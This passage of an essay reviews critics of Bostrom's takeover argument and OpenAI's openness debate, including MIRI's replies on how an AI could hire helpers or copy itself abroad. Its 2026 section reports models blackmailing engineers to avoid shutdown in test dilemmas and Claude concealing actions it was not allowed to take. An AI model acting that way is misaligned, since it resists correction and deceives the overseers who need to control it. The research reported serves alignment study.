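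The protection disappears if one consideration can grow without limit. If the machine finds a way to make the drip worth 1,000 points of pleasure, the plan scores 500 and outscores the holidays. Loosemore said that a swarm relaxation system would not rely on explicit totals like these, but it would still have to settle conflicts, and it could settle them badly if the strengths of the constraints were wrong.

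Loosemore also compared how many human-level minds of each kind existed. He counted no logic-based ones and about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, because he included people in the second group. In 2015 he acknowledged that nobody had yet built an artificial one. Humans are good evidence that such minds can be flexible and sensible, but poor evidence that they are safe with unlimited power. No human has ever had unlimited power, and some with great power ignored the pleas of the people they harmed.

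### Goertzel's six claims

Goertzel agreed with more of the takeover argument than Loosemore did, and his review is friendlier. He called *Superintelligence* an excellent book, though he thought Yudkowsky had published nearly all its main ideas earlier. Goertzel attributed six claims to the two men and gave a verdict on each:

| Claim | Goertzel's verdict |
|---|---|
| Known physics very likely allows superintelligence | Agrees |
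| Self-improving machines are a very likely route to it | Agrees |
| People will usually find it very hard to predict where a self-improving superintelligence goes | Agrees |
| An AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones | Agrees |
| A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely have goals that fit poorly with human values | Partly agrees |
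| This would quite likely end the human race | Mostly disagrees |

The fourth claim fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom. Yudkowsky worried about whether a friendly AI would stay friendly as it rewrote itself. Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, and mainly feared that those goals would be bad from the start.

Goertzel's disagreement on the last two claims is also compatible with a serious risk. Someone who gives the fifth claim a 50 percent chance, and extinction a 20 percent chance if the claim is true, puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. That person could honestly call extinction unlikely and still want governments to do a great deal about it.

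### From possible to likely

Goertzel complained that Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. He had made the same complaint about MIRI in 2010, in an essay on what he called its "Scary Idea". Bostrom was more careful than MIRI, and Goertzel could find no sentence in the book claiming that AGI would probably kill everyone, but he thought its choice of topics and wording suggested it. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", although Bostrom argues there only that doom is plausible, and there is no chapter on whether the default might be utopia. Bostrom also writes that in a fast takeoff nobody notices anything "before the game is already lost", as if a fast takeoff could not turn out well.

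These are fair criticisms of the writing. Bostrom's phrase "a plausible default outcome" combines a weak claim with a strong one. Goertzel made a similar objection to instrumental convergence, which Bostrom said would hold for a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent, and doubted anybody knew.

If nobody knows, however, Goertzel had no better grounds for optimism. He thought AGI was unlikely to kill everyone and quite likely to protect people from terrorists armed with other advanced technologies, but he admitted he could not prove it. He did identify a danger that Bostrom had treated too briefly, which is that delaying advanced AI could also delay its help in preventing catastrophes, such as one caused by engineered diseases.

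### Minds that people raise

Goertzel's best argument was that people will design the first AGIs, teach them and work with them, and that later versions will develop from there. He was replying to people at MIRI, who liked to say that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He objected that nobody is going to pick one at random. He was also unimpressed by the orthogonality thesis, because it is only a claim about what is possible "in principle". He wrote that your head could in principle spontaneously turn into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, as an example of how little such a claim establishes.

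This is a strong reply to the claim about random minds, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who expected bad goals because simple goals are easier to program. Goertzel thought this problem affected only certain designs. He thought an AI might absorb complicated human values by interacting with people, without anyone writing them down as a formula, though he conceded it could still learn the wrong lessons.

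His argument also conflicts with his own assessment of the fourth claim. If an AGI is likely to abandon its original goals as it rewrites itself, a good upbringing offers less protection than he suggested. He wanted AI to be cooperative from the start and thought this would make it less likely to misread people grotesquely, but he didn't explain why cooperation would survive when other goals did not.

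### Goals that change

In 1993 Goertzel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By 2015 he still found that definition useful for building machines, but doubted that it would describe a superintelligence. He preferred the idea of "open-ended intelligence" proposed by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe it as a process in which many different interacting agents become increasingly coordinated, without any goal given in advance. Their examples include evolution, brain development, beehives and human societies. Weinbaum told Goertzel that ability and goals develop together and cannot seriously be separated, which directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

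Goertzel illustrated the idea with children, who become interested in fundamentally different things as they grow up. He thought an AI that kept maximizing its first goal could not develop this way, so he found it very unlikely that a superintelligence would devote itself to something as stupid as paperclips. But paperclips are stupid only by the standards of someone who cares about other things. His argument has to be that no process likely to produce a superintelligence would leave it with such a simple goal. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people will build AI, and the theory does not prove it.

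He also doubted that advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves. Suppose one system can build any successor it likes, while another can build only successors that keep its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably produce the stronger successor and win a competition between them. This is an interesting objection to two of Bostrom's instrumental goals, self-preservation and the preservation of present goals. It does nothing to remove the goal of acquiring resources, since the winners in Goertzel's example care only about creating the most powerful successors they can. (He did not think a simple contest of this kind was very likely.)

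Goertzel made open-ended intelligence sound more comforting than it is. He cited mammals replacing the dinosaurs as an example of what open-ended evolution can do, and he called natural selection "extremely cruel and wasteful". A superintelligence whose goals kept changing would not pursue one bad goal forever, but people could not count on it to keep a good one either. Goertzel accepted this because he also valued the spread of intelligence, joy and growth through the universe, whether or not humans stayed at the centre of it. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed partly about what would count as a bad outcome.

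### The secret project

Goertzel objected most strongly to the idea that a small group of exceptionally clever people should build AGI in secret. Bostrom had written that an international project might need to physically isolate its scientists and let them communicate with the world through a single supervised channel. He added that, in principle, all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed only one scientist. Goertzel quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called such restrictions "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the chosen few.

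Bostrom favoured such a group because he thought controlling a superintelligence might depend on extreme intellectual ability, with little role for trial and error. Goertzel expected ordinary science and engineering to contribute more. He also had a stake in the question, since OpenCog published its code and he regarded open development as a defence. He accepted that a dictator or terrorist group could copy the code, but thought they would progress more slowly than the wider community of developers.

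Goertzel's forecast about who would build AI was better than the plan he was criticizing. He expected large companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM to drive the field, and companies did lead it. He was less consistent in opposing central control. In 2012 he had proposed an "AGI Nanny", a temporary system that would watch over dangerous technologies while more advanced AI developed gradually. He conceded it would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one. Somebody would still have had to choose its values and trust it with the power to enforce them.

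### Teaching a model why

The leading systems of 2026 are much closer to the machines Loosemore and Goertzel recommended than to those they attacked. They store their concepts in billions of numbers that programmers did not set by hand, and nobody writes their goals as a formula for them to consult. Loosemore predicted that logic-based designs would never reach human level, and the leading systems do not use them. He also predicted that the alternative would be "inherently stable", but that has not happened.

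In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what caused this behavior and how to prevent it, mostly in experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. They concluded that earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when the model had to act by itself using software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in its initial training about how AIs behave. They think much of that came from science fiction. This supports Goertzel's point that AI minds are not random, but it also shows that they can pick up bad habits from human culture.

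The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and behaved well, but this only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included good ethical reasons for the behaviour, and to about 1 percent with almost three times as much of this material.

The most surprising result came from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user had the dilemma and the model gave advice. The model never had to act in these examples, but training on them reduced its own misbehaviour to about the same level with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

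Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring does not fit these models neatly. If the two were entirely separate, teaching a model to explain good conduct to other people should have had little effect on how the model itself behaved. Poor judgement also seems to have been part of the original problem. The researchers had tried to select good examples with a second model, which scores answers during training, but it did worse than a simple filter. They suspected that this second model was also unsure what proper behaviour looked like in such situations. Loosemore was closer to the truth about the design, because values and knowledge seem to share many of the same mechanisms.

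He was wrong to expect that machinery to correct itself. The advice worked well because the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When they skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. They also made progress largely by trying one set of training data after another, the ordinary trial and error that Goertzel recommended and Bostrom expected to be of little use. That method is reasonable when a failure means a bad score on a fictional test, but it would be much less reasonable with an AI that could take over after the first mistake.

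Researchers disagree about how far such lessons carry over. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement in alignment lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs at an intermediate stage. The effects tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length, and in more realistic tests of chat and independent work, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the effects of a good upbringing, in Goertzel's sense, can fade.

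Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was also cautious about Anthropic's own methods. He wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen a small example of this when their model behaved worse in a fictional dilemma whose AI had a name other than Claude.

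Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A model that hides an action has probably registered in some way that people would object to it, and has acted anyway. Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could do this. But the model may only have been repeating a pattern from its training, without any real grasp of what people wanted. Its behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, and Lindsey's team now examines models' internal activity to work out what they were "thinking" when they acted.

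## Brundage, Geist and Ceglowski on human institutions

Loosemore and Goertzel trusted an AI's makers to raise it well, while Bostrom expected them to rush and imagined governments drawing the wrong lesson from years of safe machines. In 2015 and 2016, three critics who were not building AI turned to the institutions involved. Miles Brundage, who studied technology policy, accepted that the danger was serious and asked what firms and governments should do about it. Edward Geist, a historian who worked on nuclear security, thought the idea of an AI takeover would distract governments from more urgent problems. Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, thought it was bad for the software industry that so many of its leaders believed in the idea.

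### What Brundage found missing

Brundage, who was at Arizona State University, came to Bostrom's book from responsible innovation, the study of how a society can steer a technology while it is still taking shape. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) credited Bostrom with demolishing the "null hypothesis" that people can go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence. He complained that many press critics had only pointed out how limited present AI was, when Bostrom's point was that safety might be hard enough to need decades of work.

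He did not think Bostrom had settled whether one project could take over. Besides Hanson's objection, he cited the researcher Katja Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. If she was right, an AI that helped design itself would speed up progress less than Bostrom's growth relation suggests.

His main complaint was about the last chapters, where Bostrom turns to society as a whole. Brundage called them lucid but "fairly abstract", and was specific about what they lacked:

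- Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but hardly said which ones or how.
- He wanted AI projects to collaborate, but did not explain what would make competing companies do so, for instance by buying stakes in one another.
- He wanted scientists and engineers to take safety more seriously, but did not explain how to change their culture.
- He proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Others had long called for building values into technology, so Brundage was unsure how much this added.

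An example shows why the question about companies is hard. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100. Either can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by skipping safety tests, and counts the extra danger as a cost of 5. Skipping the tests adds 10 to its expected winnings, which outweighs the danger. If each company owned 40 percent of the other, the winner would end up with 60 and the loser with 40. Skipping the tests would then add only 2, and neither company would do it. But if one company already had an 80 percent chance of winning, the share swap would cut its expected winnings from 80 to 56, so the company most likely to build the dangerous machine would have the least reason to agree.

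Dan Gordon criticized the same gap more rudely in *Machine Smart* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), joking that Bostrom's plan would give philosophers a job for life. The gap matters because Bostrom predicted disaster only if AI's makers did not take great care, and competition affects how much care they can take. But neither reviewer refuted the takeover argument by pointing it out. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of lives, so governing it more democratically might be worthwhile even if superintelligence never came.

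### Geist's history of thinking machines

Geist (2015) was much less sympathetic. In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published on 30 July, he accused Bostrom of offering an unworkable remedy for "a problem that probably does not exist". Unlike Searle, he thought consciousness was irrelevant. He objected that AI researchers had already tried to build self-improving machines and had learned why it was difficult.

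In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell developed the General Problem Solver, a program that looked for steps that would bring it closer to its goal. In principle it could solve any fully specified symbolic problem, and Simon and Newell tried to make it improve itself. But it was bad at practical problems, because people can rarely specify those completely. By the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had concluded that almost any method of inference would suffice, since "the power resides in the knowledge". Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent just by refining how it reasons.

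His other main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could change its own concepts and its rules for discovering new rules. Lenat, who had never played the game, entered it in a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. EURISKO tried out designs in simulated battles, found loopholes in the rules and won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a completely different strategy. But most of its ideas were stupid, and Lenat, who gave himself 60 percent of the credit, had to weed them out. He also had to restrict the program's ability to modify itself, because some of the changes damaged it.

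Geist thought this was a problem for Bostrom's plan to give an AI lasting good values. He argued that a machine that gets smarter by inventing new concepts has to restate its goals in terms of them, and that no method can guarantee the goals keep their meaning. He expected them to mutate, probably into something like the biological drives to survive and reproduce. This is an odd reason to be calm, because a powerful machine that tries to survive and multiply is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, and Geist's own argument implies that nobody could prevent it.

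His reassurance therefore rests on limits to the machine's power. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had proved that the time needed to answer even a simple query grows exponentially with the amount of knowledge in the worst case. Suppose a query about n facts takes 2ⁿ steps, and a computer performs a billion steps a second. Fifty facts would take 13 days, and sixty would take 37 years. A computer a million times faster would still need 38 years for eighty facts.

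These are worst cases, though. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although nobody knows a quick way to find the best route in every case. Geist himself wrote that people rely on fallible rules of thumb for this reason, and he accepted that the technical hurdles would not prevent human-level AI. To win a conflict, an AI would only need better rules of thumb than its opponents, and Geist gave no reason why an AI's rules of thumb should stop improving at about the human level. Similarly, no program can decide every mathematical question, but programs have helped prove theorems such as the four color theorem.

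Geist was more persuasive about what states would do with ordinary AI. The Pentagon's research agency was developing drones to hunt submarines. Nuclear powers depend on submarines because an enemy cannot destroy them in a first strike without finding them, and a drone could find them without general intelligence. Geist wanted the money for Bostrom's kind of safety research to go towards existing threats such as nuclear weapons. That could be the right priority even if a takeover is possible, but only if the two causes compete for money and attention, and Geist offered no evidence that they do.

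### The cat, the emus and the desert island

Ceglowski gave his talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. It is very funny, and people still recommend it, as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* did in June 2026. He set out Bostrom's premises, then argued against them with "inside" arguments about whether the claim is true and "outside" arguments about the people who believe it.

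Ceglowski argued that Stephen Hawking, however brilliant, could not talk his cat into a carrier, and that an AI sitting on a server would also have to get its way by talking. Einstein could pick the cat up, but his intelligence would not help him do it. Ceglowski added that even organized groups can fail against less intelligent opponents, as Australian soldiers did in the 1930s when they went after emus with machine guns and the birds scattered.

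MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that an AI with this problem could hire somebody online to catch the cat. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and respond to money and blackmail. As for the emus, repeated encounters favour the side that adapts. People once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu war does show that the cleverer side can lose the first encounter, which would matter if people noticed an AI's failed attempt and responded.

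Several of the other inside arguments got equally direct answers:

| Ceglowski's argument | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can become a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of the brain that does neurosurgery. | A program can patch its own code and restart, or build an improved copy. |
| Children need years among other people before they become intelligent. | Software can pool experience. A year of data from Britain's National Health Service equals about 50,000 years of one doctor's practice. |
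| The smartest person he ever met lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. | Companies profit from more capable systems, and it is easier to specify maximizing than laziness. |
| People cannot even build a secure webcam, so they will not program perfect ethics. | Then they should build machines for limited tasks that can tolerate mistakes. |

Ceglowski's argument about webcams supports Bostrom's position more than his own. Careless programmers are more likely to give a machine the wrong goals, and an AI that was good at hacking could exploit insecure devices.

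Ceglowski's desert island argument is harder to dismiss. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor, but they cannot build a boat. Ceglowski said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded in the same way, would need centuries to make a microchip, because much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to a civilization. MIRI answered that one rack of servers could hold several villages of Einsteins, who would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge and instantly share whatever they learned. On the island, these Einsteins would have plenty of knowledge and colleagues, but still no mines, power stations or chip factories.

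MIRI's answer about the cat partly fills this gap. An AI with an internet connection is not isolated, because it can pay people to work for it. Hanson thought that this need for trade would prevent a takeover, but it gives people leverage only if they know whom they are working for and are willing to stop. The takeover argument therefore requires that firms and governments keep supplying the AI, out of ignorance or for profit, until it no longer needs them. Neither Ceglowski nor MIRI asked how long the AI would need them.

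### The people who believe it

In his outside arguments, Ceglowski asked the audience to imagine robed visitors who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. If they also live in a remote compound and speak in unison, he argued, they are probably in a cult, however good their arguments sound. He thought belief in superintelligence resembled a religion, with a godlike being, a feeling of urgency, requests for money and, by his count, four routes to immortality.

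MIRI objected that this kind of argument works equally well against true and false claims. Norman Borlaug, whose crops saved a great many people from hunger, would have sounded absurd if he had predicted saving a billion lives. MIRI's objection is correct, but a listener can still use how a claim appears to decide how sceptical to be at the start. Suppose that one in a thousand claims about the end of the world as we know it is true, and that true claims survive an hour of questioning 90 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent. A claim that survives then has only a 1.8 percent chance of being true. If the questioner is so good that only one false claim in a thousand survives, the chance is about 47 percent.

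Ceglowski described himself as "an incredibly persuadable person" who used to drive home terrified by radio programmes about UFOs. Someone so easily persuaded should not change his mind much after hearing a clever argument, but a 1.8 percent chance of catastrophe would still be worth investigating. He had opened his talk with an example of such an investigation. In 1945, physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and they worked out the answer before testing one.

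Defenders of the takeover argument also complained that Ceglowski ignored the published replies to his objections, and would have argued differently if Bostrom had been in the room with time to respond. This is fair for much of the talk, since Bostrom had already explained, for example, how an AI without a body might get help. MIRI noted that Ceglowski also misstated Bostrom's claim about self-improvement, which was that it would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent machine would want it. Still, MIRI praised Ceglowski for laying out the full argument well, and the published replies do not fully answer the point about the island.

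They also do not address his claim about how the belief affects powerful people. Ceglowski said some technologists used the prospect of an AI takeover to justify taking over first. He called this "AI cosplay", and thought believers in Silicon Valley were treating Bostrom's six superpowers as a checklist for themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. MIRI doubted that people interested in AI safety were worse in this respect than other programmers, and neither side had data. Ceglowski predicted that ordinary voters would eventually turn against being manipulated. He thought the urgent questions were about surveillance and how people could use AI to exploit one another.

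### The proponents turn to policy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) gave a more constructive answer in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they were still revising in 2018. They assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked how that should change people's politics, whatever they were. They called this a "vector field" approach, because it gives a direction of change from each political starting point.

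For instance, someone who gives redistribution a low priority today has reason to give it a higher one when it becomes very cheap. If the economy doubled about six times, to between 50 and 75 times its size, paying everyone in the world $40,000 a year would take 5 percent of world output. The three also argued that everyone should share in the benefits because everyone, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, would share the risk.

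Bostrom and colleagues wrote more about institutions than Bostrom had in his book. They warned that developers in a race might neglect safety, and that governments might rush through bad rules or fail to update good ones. They also argued that consent would offer almost no protection if an AI could persuade almost anyone of anything. Because countries take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, they wanted governments to be able to make and enforce global decisions much faster, or else to slow AI development until governments could keep up.

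The paper adds to the takeover argument without revising it. It still includes a project with a decisive strategic advantage among the possibilities, and doesn't try to show how likely that is. It also gives the singleton a more positive role. If nothing else could stop rival powers from causing a global catastrophe, the paper says, somebody should be able to form a singleton or impose intensive surveillance. Ceglowski would hardly have found this reassuring. The paper gives Brundage, who is thanked in it for comments, a much fuller list of aims, but leaves concrete proposals to later research. It describes how institutions ought to behave without showing how real ones will behave.

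### Slowing an AI down and resisting one

By late 2026 the public had noticed AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten US states that November. Those votes restrict where companies can build but don't regulate their AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) noted that a bill in Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI had not become law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a suit that was only weeks old. Some earlier laws do bind developers. The European Union's AI Act makes companies with the most capable general models assess and reduce serious risks, and California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Neither law requires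 a company to get permission before training a model.

This record counts against Bostrom's picture of officials who see no reason to worry, but it does not show that officials can stop anyone. Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that an agreement among fewer than ten people could slow the race. Irving added that the heads of AI companies do not want to act unilaterally, the problem Brundage raised in 2015. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, is more confident in institutions. According to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, he argues that people who fear an all-powerful AI misunderstand how societies shape technology, and he recommends rules for particular uses.

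Rules of this kind work on companies, which have offices, bank accounts and something to lose. The rules can slow development or make it more careful, and a legislature can take two years to pass them without much harm, as long as it finishes before anyone builds a dangerous system. But they can't restrain software that has already copied itself onto computers in other countries. To resist such software, people would have to detect it, cut off its power and network connections, and freeze the money it used to pay its helpers. Davis's off switch also requires somebody to notice in time and be free to use it.

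How much institutions can do at that point depends on the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, they could use only what they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn saw that decisions would have to be made much faster than a treaty could be negotiated, but they named no institution that could make such decisions.

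## OpenAI's founding and the case for many AI systems

In December 2015 some people who feared a single dominant AI founded OpenAI, a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman became its co-chairs. In its launch statement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. It said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

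The founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that they worried mainly about Google, which owned the AI company DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the proper use was not obvious.

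These plans are hard to reconcile. If being first matters as much as Bostrom thought, the five people would hold the kind of power they wanted to keep from Google. Hanson thought it matters less, which would mean there was less reason to hurry.

### Many AIs against Dr. Evil

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy when OpenAI launched. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted much of the interview in his reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping a Dr. Evil who used its work. Altman answered that humanity can restrain its bad members because most people are good, and that similarly "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Bostrom's *Strategic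 Implications of Openness in AI Development* later quoted another remark by Musk, that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

For this to work, several things have to be true:

1. Many people and organizations have AI systems of similar strength.
2. No system improves so fast that it leaves the others behind before they can respond.
3. Stopping an attack does not cost vastly more than launching one.
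4. Each system does what its owner wants.
5. Most owners want to stop attackers, and they cooperate when they need to.

Hanson's argument that innovations spread supports the first two. The third is harder to judge, and a well-meaning majority does not guarantee it. Suppose people who would misuse AI control 1 percent of the world's AI capacity. The defenders have 99 times as much, so they can hold out if blocking an attack takes less than 99 times the resources needed to launch it. Bostrom worried about a cheap engineered microbe that would be prohibitively expensive to protect against. If the microbe costs $1 million and the protection costs $1 billion, the defenders need 1,000 times the attackers' resources but have only 99 times as much.

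### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander attacked the fourth condition. He complained that Levy and the founders kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. He wrote that if Dr. Evil could control the first one, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because controlling it at all would be the hard part.

Alexander preferred to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a head start. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first switched on.

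Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI passed slowly through the human level, because there would then probably be many roughly equal systems, which people could adjust until they cooperated. But he feared a "hard takeoff", his term for a sudden jump in what AI can do. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. He wrote that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He also suspected that researchers with an AI as smart as a cow might reach human level mainly by simulating more neurons.

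He was largely right about size, since much of the progress in language models has come from making them bigger, but the timing has been very different. When Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, companies had been selling weaker models for years, and Anthropic had at least one rival at about the same level. So far this favours OpenAI's founders on the first two conditions, though it leaves open what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

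Alexander also thought the founders were defending against a fairly mild danger. He noted that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. He argued that if an AI could defeat the US military before anyone noticed, takeoff would be fast, and giving away the research would be a mistake. He would also much prefer Google secretly taking over the world to human extinction.

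This part of the essay is less convincing because it relies on a government that can still restrain the company, and people might have no way to remove a bad ruler who controlled a superintelligence. It also helps to know who Dr. Good is, but Bostrom remarked in a note that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are.

Bill Hibbard, who had earlier objected to the smiley-face scenario, defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. He considered takeoff speed in terms of how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a great deal, Dr. Amoral could download the plans but lack the computing power to run them.

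### "Less open"

On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, the research director, replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff. He said that if one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

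He offered no counter-argument. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in the company's name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk was suing the company, to show that he had never thought its mission was to give AGI away. The main text of its post stops the quotation just before Sutskever adds that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk had also told Altman a few days before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

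Sutskever's position is a sensible response to Alexander, but it gives up much of the founders' original argument. People who only receive the benefits of an AI cannot use it to restrain whoever controls it. Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. But even before the launch, he had privately proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

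Brockman was still making both arguments in March 2016. In answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*, he wrote that OpenAI might eventually withhold dangerous technology, and that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". If OpenAI did withhold technology, the second argument would depend on other developers to supply those agents.

### Bostrom on openness

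Bostrom (2016) released his paper on openness as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed with one another about openness. Bostrom distinguished the control problem, which is how to make AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people in charge of AI to serve the common good.

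He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits. His main objection was that it also narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose the work needed to control an AI takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A project with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead cannot. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

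More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three developers and 88 percent with twenty. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this argument to OpenAI itself. It argues that having a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

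Openness could even help a small group win. In a simplified model from one of Bostrom's notes, an AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working alone for y years then succeeds with probability

(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

Suppose building the AI requires three ideas, and each researcher has a one in a thousand chance per year of finding each idea. If each group keeps its work secret, ten researchers have a 0.09 percent chance of building the AI within ten years, and a hundred researchers have a 25 percent chance. If others have already published two of the three ideas, the chances rise to 9.5 percent and 63 percent. The large group is still more likely to succeed, but the small group's chances have risen about a hundredfold.

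Bostrom expected this effect when computing power is already plentiful and one last idea is missing. If computing power is scarce, openness favours whoever can pay for the hardware. OpenAI's leaders did not realize until early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power and that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Publishing algorithms does little to create many equal AIs when only a few companies can afford to train them.

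Bostrom did favour some kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't give away too much else. Outsiders could be especially useful in checking safety, because developers get less objective feedback about it than about capability and can more easily fool themselves. He wrote that Sutskever's approach of starting open and closing later would avoid some of the danger, but that a policy a company can reverse is not a "credible commitment" to share advanced AI.

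### No single winner, but still unsafe

Peter McCluskey's 2014 *Book review* of *Superintelligence* had raised a related problem. He thought Bostrom overestimated the probability of a takeoff within days, and said this was almost the only reason they disagreed about how likely a single winner was. But he had the impression that Bostrom doubted people could do much about the risks of a world with several superhuman AIs. McCluskey wanted more work on whether such AIs would merge into a singleton and how they would treat less intelligent beings. If they had unfriendly values, he asked, "what can humans do to bargain for a habitable niche?"

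Bostrom had described multipolar outcomes at length in the book, so the complaint is fair mainly when applied to how to improve them. A commenter on the review, whom McCluskey calls Paul, thought a singleton was not very likely but that most of the problems Bostrom discussed would remain without one. For example, having rivals would not correct an AI's goals if they were wrong.

The 2016 paper explains why rivalry among AIs might not protect people. Bostrom pointed out that modern humans constantly competed with one another, yet this did little to protect the other hominid species of the time. Several AIs could likewise hold one another in check and still divide up everything people need.

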